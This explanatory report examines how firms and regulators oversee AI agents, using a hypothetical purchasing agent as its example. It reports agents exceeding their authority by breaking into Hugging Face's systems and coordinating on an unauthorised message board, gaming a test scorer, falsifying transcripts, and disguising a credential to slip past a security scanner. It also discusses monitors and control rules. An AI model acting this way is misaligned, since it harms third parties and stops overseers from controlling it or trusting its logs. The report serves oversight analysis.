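People may reject plans more often because a plan arrives once, takes a minute to read and determines everything that follows. The furniture maker's manager could likewise decide afresh each month which suppliers to use and how much stock to hold, then defer to the agent on individual orders. The 39 per cent figure does not show that this would improve purchasing, since some rejected plans may have been better than their replacements.

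Anthropic's own solution was an automated check, which it made the default for new sessions on several subscription plans from 14 August. The check blocks actions that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems. It blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the tester study. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its Claude apps would use the check by default from the following week.

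In one case inside Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and the check stopped Claude when it tried to grant full administrative control. The check mainly covers actions that exceed the agent's authority or cause irreversible harm, so a clumsy but harmless program would pass. Customers who rely on it alone are therefore holding most of the agent's choices to a more lenient standard than irrationality review. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because customers can leave agents running longer when they do not have to approve each step.

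### When output doubled and reviewers ran short

Companies face a similar problem when agents produce more work than staff can read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double output within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to shared code. Colleagues usually review the changes before they are merged, or accepted into that code.

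The study covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the company attributed about 90 per cent of its pull requests to AI. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, output per active developer reached 2.09 times its earlier level.

| | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
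| Share that any person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. Reviewers responded mainly by approving more changes without comment.

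The merge rate fell only slightly, and the share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes declined a little. These figures could mean that the lost human review had caught few serious faults, that the AI reviewers caught them instead, or that faults were getting through and nobody had found them yet.

A revert happens only if somebody notices a fault and chooses to undo the change rather than repair it. When fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer faults. He and colleagues also looked for repairs, and found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But they could not see which files each change touched, so they could not tell whether a fix repaired the earlier change. The study was also too short to catch some faults, such as code that becomes hard to modify a year later.

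The number of reverts can also grow while their share stays flat. When developers produced 1.8 times as many pull requests, they produced about 1.4 times as many reverts. The merge rate is even less informative, because lenient reviewers would keep it high. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but that they cannot rule out some loss of quality.

Reverts have another drawback as evidence for choosing between irrationality review and merits review: programmers undo changes that break something, but tend to leave code that works even if it is slower or clumsier than it could have been. A company could have no reverts and still lose a great deal from inferior choices. It could learn more by asking experienced programmers to review a random sample of merged changes from before and after the increase, without telling them which period each change came from.

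It is less clear that reviewers are more lenient towards AI's work than people's. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to receive human review and took about 20 per cent longer to go from first review to merging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than others, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

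The same analysis found that the human review rate fell below 30 per cent for contributors it calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents. But their rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, compared with about 80 per cent for pull requests generally. Some of them evidently already worked with little review.

Studies of open-source software are also mixed. *On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most pull requests by a person working with AI were closed without explicit review. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than people's, but that those from four of the five agents drew more comments. At the company He and colleagues studied, a shortage of reviewers' time explains the decline in review at least as well as special trust in AI does.

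### How often longer tasks needed help

OpenAI's researchers still intervened often in longer work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) looks at coding-agent tasks, assigned by its staff, that would take a person four to eight hours. Over the previous six months, a human had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful ones.

This is a reason to supervise such agents, but it does not show how many of the tasks would have failed without help. Some interventions may have prevented failure, while others may have saved a few minutes or made the result worse. The figure also covers only tasks whose outcome an AI classifier could determine.

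Anthropic reports that between August and December 2025, its own staff's average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Better agents probably needed less help, but the figures cannot show whether intervening less often improved the work.

Supervising every task more closely is becoming harder. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 working days of agent activity for each working day of human labour, and more of its researchers were running several agents at once.

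### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately, without access to the internet. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 of the agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack.

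OpenAI had given many of the agents tasks that were impossible to complete as set. These agents tried to find out how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's own account, and the two reports together provide enough detail to sort the agents' actions into rough categories.

| What agents did | How it fits the standard |
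|---|---|
| Broke into another company's systems | Outside their scope of authority |
| Exchanged messages with agents working on other tasks | Outside their scope of authority |
| Treated another agent's go-ahead as permission | A failure of the process limb, leading to an act outside their scope |
| Tried to satisfy a check that the scorer did not make | A mistake, but one with a reasonable basis |
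| Left notes for their own later use where other agents could find them | A locally sensible step in a bad course |

OpenAI could have stopped the most serious acts without deciding whether they were irrational, because it had never authorised an attack on anyone outside the test. METR describes agents that joined the attack even though they recognised that it was beyond their task, while others refused. One agent reasoned that its instructions did not cover Hugging Face and paused, but continued when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline.

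The standard is less decisive if a reviewer ignores scope. The agents had read a published description of the test and so thought the scorer would check how they had found their answers. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Their mistake was not absurd, and a reviewer who asked only whether the attack served the goal of passing might have called it rational. The attack clearly fails the outcome limb when judged by OpenAI's aims, because nobody running a test wants to harm another company.

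In this case, the lack of any review mattered more than the standard of review. A team at OpenAI had seen an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not understand the significance of this. OpenAI normally used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its agents, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made that estimate after studying the incident, so the estimate is a poor guide to how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar one.

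The incident also suggests that agents need closer supervision when they cannot complete a task by permitted means, because they then have more reason to try forbidden ones. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and those 198 accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. If the furniture maker tells its agent to find cartons at a price no supplier offers, it should let the agent report failure and should check what the agent does after several unsuccessful attempts.

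Logs need protection too, because a reviewer applying the process limb depends on them. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that these cases were easy to notice and rarely seemed intended to deceive people. A firm should still keep its logs where the agent cannot alter them.

METR's findings have limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had so much material to review that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says it noted any omission important to its conclusions.

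Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models, too, hacked real systems during testing before release.

### Reviewing a sequence of actions

*Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes milder problems that OpenAI had already seen during limited internal use of a model that could work for very long periods.

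In one case, OpenAI told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results on a public website. The model followed those instead, after spending an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked it. The results were good enough for other participants to use in setting new records. Like the £60,000 carton contract, the public post was outside the agent's authority, however valuable it was.

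In another case, a security scanner blocked the model from using a credential, and the model disguised the credential to get it past the scanner. According to OpenAI, each step can look acceptable on its own while the sequence leads to something nobody would approve. A control that examined only one action at a time missed the workaround, but a person reading the model's comments could have caught it, because the model had told the user that it was avoiding the scanner.

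OpenAI paused access to the model and built a monitor that reads the whole course of a session. The monitor can pause the work and alert the user, who can resume it if the alarm is false. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It does not report how often the monitor raises false alarms.

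OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack. After the attack, it introduced a stricter rule for severe alerts. Staff must pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

This reverses the burden, which in irrationality review falls on the reviewer. That makes sense when a pause wastes some computing time but a mistake could damage another company. A pause is also less drastic than replacing the agent's decision, because the agent can resume from the same point if its work turns out to be sound.

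### Choices that produce no incident

OpenAI learned of these problems because they left visible signs, such as a service failure, a security alert or a public posting. An agent that steers purchases towards its developer's partner might leave no such signs. None of the common reasons Anthropic lists for interrupting Claude Code concerns a conflict of interest, perhaps because such conflicts are rare in programming or because users don't notice them.

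The developers also control most of the evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI decide which figures to publish about products they sell, and both use AI to classify much of the underlying activity. Anthropic says privacy rules prevent its staff from checking the conversations by hand. Claude may miss its own biases when it classifies its own sessions.

Anthropic and OpenAI have given some outsiders access. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) describes a pilot with METR and research groups at Stanford and Oxford. OpenAI invited METR to study the Hugging Face attack, but METR examined only the agents' conduct in that incident, not their ordinary work.

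An investigator looking for self-serving choices would need records of ordinary work, including the options the agent rejected. Figures on approvals and completed tasks would not be enough, because each of the furniture maker's 4,000 overpriced orders would count as an approved action and a successful purchase.

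## Standards that vary review by stakes, conflict of interest or audit

Lawmakers and researchers have written several standards for overseeing AI systems, but none of those discussed here makes irrationality the threshold for overruling a choice. Most specify when a person should review a decision, or what a firm should know about its system before relying on it. English judges also review some decisions more closely than others, depending on the contract, the power, the decision-maker and the interests affected, but they do so within one test. The AI standards can change who reviews a decision, when they review it and what they ask.

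### The power to override in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. It mainly binds providers, the companies that put the systems on the market. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a provider must design a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret its output, decide not to use it, "disregard, override or reverse" its output, and bring it to a safe halt.

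Article 14 does not require an output to be irrational before an overseer can reverse it. The overseer can also reverse it because another option looks slightly better or because circumstances have changed. A company could still adopt its own policy that staff overrule only irrational choices, but it would have to be careful, since the Act requires overseers to have the authority to act when needed.

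Deployers, the organisations that use these systems, have lighter duties. On Gardhouse and colleagues' reading, a deployer must appoint competent overseers, monitor the system and suspend it when risks to health, safety or fundamental rights arise. It is unclear whether the deployer must also carry out the oversight measures the provider designed. A company could therefore comply while ignoring purchases that merely waste its money.

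The high-risk duties will take effect on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Many agents will fall outside them, because a system is high-risk only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use is in a listed area such as education or justice. Buying cartons is not a listed use. The duties could apply to the furniture maker if it sold in the EU and used an agent to choose which job applicants there to interview.

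Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that stopping or reversing an agent will always work. An automatic shutdown requires someone to predict what should trigger it, and a reversal requires a safe earlier state to return to. Even a perfect override button would not help an overseer who saw nothing wrong with the agent's choice.

### Approval according to risk and track record

In May 2026, researchers, AI companies and government institutes met in Singapore to discuss AI safety, and then put forward ten principles for managing AI agents. The principle on human oversight calls for human decisions at defined points, because nobody can approve every step of a long task, and for closer oversight of actions that are riskier, more sensitive or harder to reverse.

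The deployer decides whether to require approval before an action, monitor the agent as it works, review finished decisions in batches, have other AI systems help, or combine these methods. Singapore's guidance lists four reasons to require approval: high stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. These reasons apply whether or not the agent's choice is a bad one. A manager would see an excellent non-refundable purchase as well as a terrible one, and could decide each afresh.

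Batch review can double as pattern review, but only if the reviewer compares the decisions instead of working through them one at a time.

Under the same principle, deployers can relax approval as an agent proves reliable. How long this takes depends on the error rate they need to rule out. An agent with a 1 per cent error rate has only about a 5 per cent chance of placing 300 orders without a mistake, so 300 clean orders are fairly good evidence of a lower rate. Ruling out a disaster that happens once in 10,000 orders would take about 30,000 clean orders. A minimum standard based on human performance would give deployers a target but would not shorten the trial.

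The record also leaves out mistakes that nobody recognises, so an agent that favours an affiliated supplier could still earn more freedom. The Singapore group acknowledged a related gap in its principles, which address agents that malfunction or are compromised or misused, but not agents that work exactly as built while pursuing the wrong goals.

### Deferring to a system that has passed an audit

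American judges have long reviewed government agencies that know more about their subjects than the courts do. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, draws lessons from this for using AI to govern AI. A judge who cannot tell whether a technical decision is correct can still check that the agency considered the evidence and gave its true reasons. Caputo suggests similar requirements for AI systems, and says a person might make the final decision on matters such as risk thresholds.

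This is close to the process limb and has the same weakness if the system's stated reasons are unreliable. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) addresses that problem. Courts that relied on explanations of AI outputs might learn only that the agency could "tell a good story" about them, so the article proposes "deference to audit", under which judges would ask how well the agency had tested its system.

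The agency would keep a dossier on each system it relied on, recording what the system decides, where its data came from, how accurate it is for different groups, how testers tried to make it fail and how it has changed. Higher stakes would require more detail, so a system that recommends refusing disability benefits would need far more than one that sorts mail. If the agency met the audit standards and had independent verification, a court would presume that the technical part of its decision was reasonable. Otherwise, the agency would face more sceptical review.

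Despite the presumption, a claimant could win by identifying a specific flaw, such as a bias the tests had missed, but not merely by asserting that AI is untrustworthy.

An audit is also evidence only about the version tested. Caputo would require an agency to update the dossier and give notice when a change to the system significantly affects its results, its reasoning or the people it affects. The furniture maker could similarly give 200 past purchasing briefs to the old and new versions of its agent. If the new version chose a different supplier in 60 cases, the old version's record would be weak evidence about the new one.

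An audit could reveal a bias in the furniture maker's agent even if each order looks reasonable, provided the auditor thought to test for it. But an agent that does well in tests may still order cartons that arrive two months late, so the firm would also need a way to catch absurd orders.

Caputo also suggests monitoring the human reviewers. An official who never rejects the system's recommendations, or who approves them faster than anyone could read them, is probably not reviewing them. A lack of rejections is a less useful sign under irrationality review, because a careful manager with a good agent would reject very little. The firm would therefore also need a record of the manager's doubts.

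Auditing may be cheaper than reviewing each decision because one evaluation can support many decisions. Caputo writes that the proposal fails and adds another layer of procedure if the cost of auditing rises in step with the complexity of the systems. Agencies would have to try auditing to find out whether its cost rises this way.

### Checking an act before it takes effect

*Law at the Speed of AI*, a proposal from November 2026, would control individual acts instead of certifying the whole system. A company would set out its agent's authority in legal instruments, written partly in ordinary language and partly in code. Separate software would check each legally significant act before it took effect. The software could allow the act, deny it, forward it to the system responsible for the relevant contract, or escalate it to a person.

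The software would escalate an act only if the terms did not settle the matter or reserved it for a person. Whoever received the request would approve one specified act, and the software would carry out only that act. The agent could not suppress or bypass the request.

The furniture maker could use this to enforce its £20,000 cap, so the software would deny the £60,000 contract. It would still allow the £19,000 cartons, which are within the cap, unless someone had also written a term about delivery dates. *Law at the Speed of AI* accepts that its terms cannot constrain conduct that their drafters forgot to cover. In its example, an online business misleads customers about prices while staying within its spending limit and dealing only with approved parties.

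A drafter can reduce this problem by adding a broader standard, such as a ban on misleading customers, and having an AI evaluator apply it. The furniture maker could use "an order no reasonable buyer would place" as such a standard. Irrationality review would then happen before the order was placed, and the software would refer any order that seemed to fail the review to the manager. This would work only if the evaluator could tell an absurd order from an unfamiliar one.

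Another component would learn from the responsible person's earlier decisions. It could deny an act, narrow the agent's authority or request more approval, but it could not allow anything that the terms prohibited. If the manager kept approving the same kind of order, the component could propose a new term for the manager to approve once. This could mean fewer requests, but it could also turn a manager's careless habit into a rule.

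After too many requests, the software would restrict the agent further or require a second approver. It would record who approved each act, but it could not make the approver think about the act.

Nobody has measured how well the full scheme works. The proposal cites tests of simpler controls by Kereopa-Yorke and Praino, who placed software rules around four AI models that answered public-sector questions. Across about 12,600 responses, the rules improved every model. But those tests involved single answers, and the researchers' recommendations exclude AI agents. The furniture maker would have to pay people to draft and update the terms, and badly drafted terms could do more harm than good.

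### Intervention as an exception

A firm that follows all these proposals could easily interrupt its agent too often. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, argues that users should not have to watch an AI system in detail or correct it routinely. If they have to, the firm should replace or reconfigure the system. Too little trust creates unnecessary work and makes people and AI perform worse together, while too much trust lets expensive or dangerous mistakes through.

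For Herrmann, an intervention is a temporary change after which the system resumes its normal work. In one example, a warehouse system decides when to reorder goods and another system chooses the supplier. A manager might delay one order until a storm has passed, then let the systems carry on. If the manager keeps having to make the same correction, that is a reason to change the system permanently.

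This is a reason to intervene rarely, but not to wait for an irrational choice. The order before the storm may have been sensible, and Herrmann would also let users intervene to gain an advantage. They could even intervene to learn. For example, a plant operator with a spare pump ready could ignore an AI system's advice to replace the old one, to see whether it fails. Under irrationality review, the operator would have to follow any reasonable advice and could not test it this way.

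Herrmann ranks six kinds of intervention by the mental effort they require. Rejecting a single decision is among the easiest, while changing several decisions that affect one another is the hardest. The ranking comes from a theory of how people plan, not from an experiment, so a firm cannot use it to estimate how many mistakes its managers would make. It is still a useful warning that cancelling an order may be simple, but changing a purchasing policy may affect production in ways the manager does not expect.

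The table compares these approaches with irrationality review, as a firm might use them.

| Approach | What prompts intervention | Who reviews | Main cost | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrationality review | An indefensible result or process | The principal | Investigating suspicious choices | Small biases and reasonable but costly choices |
| Article 14 | The overseer's judgement | A person the deployer appoints | Training overseers and building controls | Problems the overseer does not notice |
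| Singapore principle | Risk, irreversibility or unusual behaviour | A person, sometimes with AI help | Delay and repeated approvals | Harmful goals behind ordinary actions |
| Deference to audit | Poor testing or a specific flaw | Auditors, then a court | Testing and documentation | Rare failures and untested biases |
| Checks before execution | A breach of the terms or an unresolved case | Software, then a person | Drafting and updating terms | Anything the terms leave out |
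| Intervention by exception | An unusual situation | The user | Designing controls and explanations | Problems that look like normal operation |

### An illustration with the purchasing agent

The furniture maker could combine parts of these approaches. The scheme below is an untested illustration with invented costs. It is for the larger version of the firm, whose agent places 10,000 orders a year at about £1,000 each. Software first blocks anything outside the agent's scope of authority.

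| Decision | Who reviews it | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| An act that is hard to reverse, such as paying a non-refundable deposit | The manager, before the act | Merits review |
| An order from a supplier in which the agent or its developer has a stake | The manager, before the order, with an independent quote | Merits review |
| Routine orders as a group | An experienced buyer, using a random sample | Pattern review |
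| Any other single order | The manager, after an alert or complaint | Irrationality review |

The software blocks the £60,000 contract. The £19,000 carton order triggers an alert because of its delivery date, and the manager cancels it. The £10,300 order stands if the supplier is independent. If the agent's developer earns a commission from that supplier, the manager makes the decision from scratch and may well choose the £10,000 offer instead.

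The scheme would be slower to catch the agent that followed a hidden instruction and placed forty orders at 20 per cent above the market price. Each order might pass without an alert. The buyer could discover the premium in a later sample, but the firm would probably have paid by then.

Suppose the manager approves 100 hard-to-reverse acts a year at £50 each and examines 200 alerts at £10 each. Adding £6,000 for the sample brings the cost of these parts of the scheme to £13,000 a year. Getting a fresh price for every order would cost £150,000.

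Reviewing the affiliated supplier is much more expensive. Re-pricing all its orders would cost £90,000, so the firm would gain only £30,000 even if the review prevented the entire £120,000 overcharge. If banning the supplier instead meant paying £20 more on each of the 2,000 orders it deserved to win, the ban would cost £40,000 and leave the firm £80,000 better off.

Removing a conflict of interest can be better than reviewing the decisions it affects. Review might be preferable if the supplier received only a few large orders, because checking them would take little work.

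The firm could relax some checks as evidence accumulates. After enough clean results, it might review a smaller sample, then return to the original size when the developer updates the model. It should keep requiring approval for irreversible acts for longer, since a good record on small orders is poor evidence about rare disasters.

### If the conflict is unknown

The scheme gives closer review to orders in which the developer has a stake, but the firm may not know about it. The firm could require the developer to disclose commissions and ownership links, and ask for audit rights in the contract. Caputo recommends audit rights for government agencies and argues that a system too secret to evaluate should not make decisions about people's rights. Carton orders matter less, but a developer's refusal to disclose its commissions would still be a good reason to use another agent.

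Pattern review could reveal an undisclosed conflict of interest, but it can also raise false suspicions. If the firm tests 100 suppliers and flags any result with less than a 5 per cent chance of arising by luck, about five suppliers will look favoured even if the agent has no bias. The firm should check those suppliers in a new sample before it accuses anyone or changes its instructions.

An agent can be biased without having a stake in the outcome. For example, an agent that prefers polished catalogue prose may favour many unrelated suppliers, and a list of commissions would not reveal that bias. The buyer might find it by judging the cartons without seeing the catalogue descriptions.

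### If the reviewer is not competent enough

An audit moves the problem of competence from the principal to the auditor. Caputo notes that courts can verify that an agency followed a testing procedure, but not that the procedure was adequate. Auditors inside the agency may also lack independence or share its blind spots. Caputo therefore proposes combining internal teams with outside government auditors and central review of the systems with the greatest effects, and says the outside auditors would need more technical capacity.

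The furniture maker could not afford a comparable arrangement alone. If 100 customers of the same developer shared a £50,000 audit, each would pay £500. But if the developer chose and paid the auditor, it could prefer one who asked easy questions. An audit of general office purchasing might also reveal little about buying steel or cartons, so the furniture maker would still need to test the agent on its own orders.

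Auditors also need the right information. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the EU Act does not require the companies behind the underlying models to disclose enough for close oversight of agents. Without seeing inside the model, a competent auditor could rerun purchasing decisions and compare the results, but might not be able to explain an unusual pattern.

If nobody can judge a proposal well, the scheme has no way to supply the missing knowledge. The manager could still start small, for example by ordering three months' stock instead of a year's and checking whether the agent's price forecast was right. The firm would lose some of the bulk discount, but a bad forecast would cost it less.

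### If AI reviewers make the same mistakes

Using AI for routine checks would save staff time, but several AI reviewers may be little better than one. If three reviewers each miss a tenth of bad orders and their mistakes are independent, only one bad order in 1,000 will get past all three. But if 5 per cent of bad orders fall into a blind spot that all three share, at least 5 per cent will get through, however many reviewers with the same blind spot the firm adds.

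*Law at the Speed of AI* recommends separating checks across different models, methods and organisations. It cites research in which AI evaluators scored their own outputs more favourably than other models' outputs, and in which agents colluded through hidden signals. A fixed rule about delivery dates would have neither weakness, but it could not show whether a supplier was reliable.

An experiment with an office vending machine shows why a firm should test its AI supervisor under different conditions. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that Claude ran the machine at a loss, partly because it sold metal cubes below cost. Anthropic later used better models and tools and added a second AI agent as chief executive. Results improved substantially in Anthropic's offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Although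 the experiment does not isolate the AI supervisor's effect, the supervisor did not prevent purchases that most human managers would have questioned at once.

The firm could let an AI reviewer block or escalate orders but not approve anything the firm's other rules prohibit. This limits the damage from a reviewer that is too lenient, but an overcautious one could still block good orders or cause the firm to break a contract. The firm should therefore have a buyer examine samples of both the orders the reviewer blocked and those it passed.
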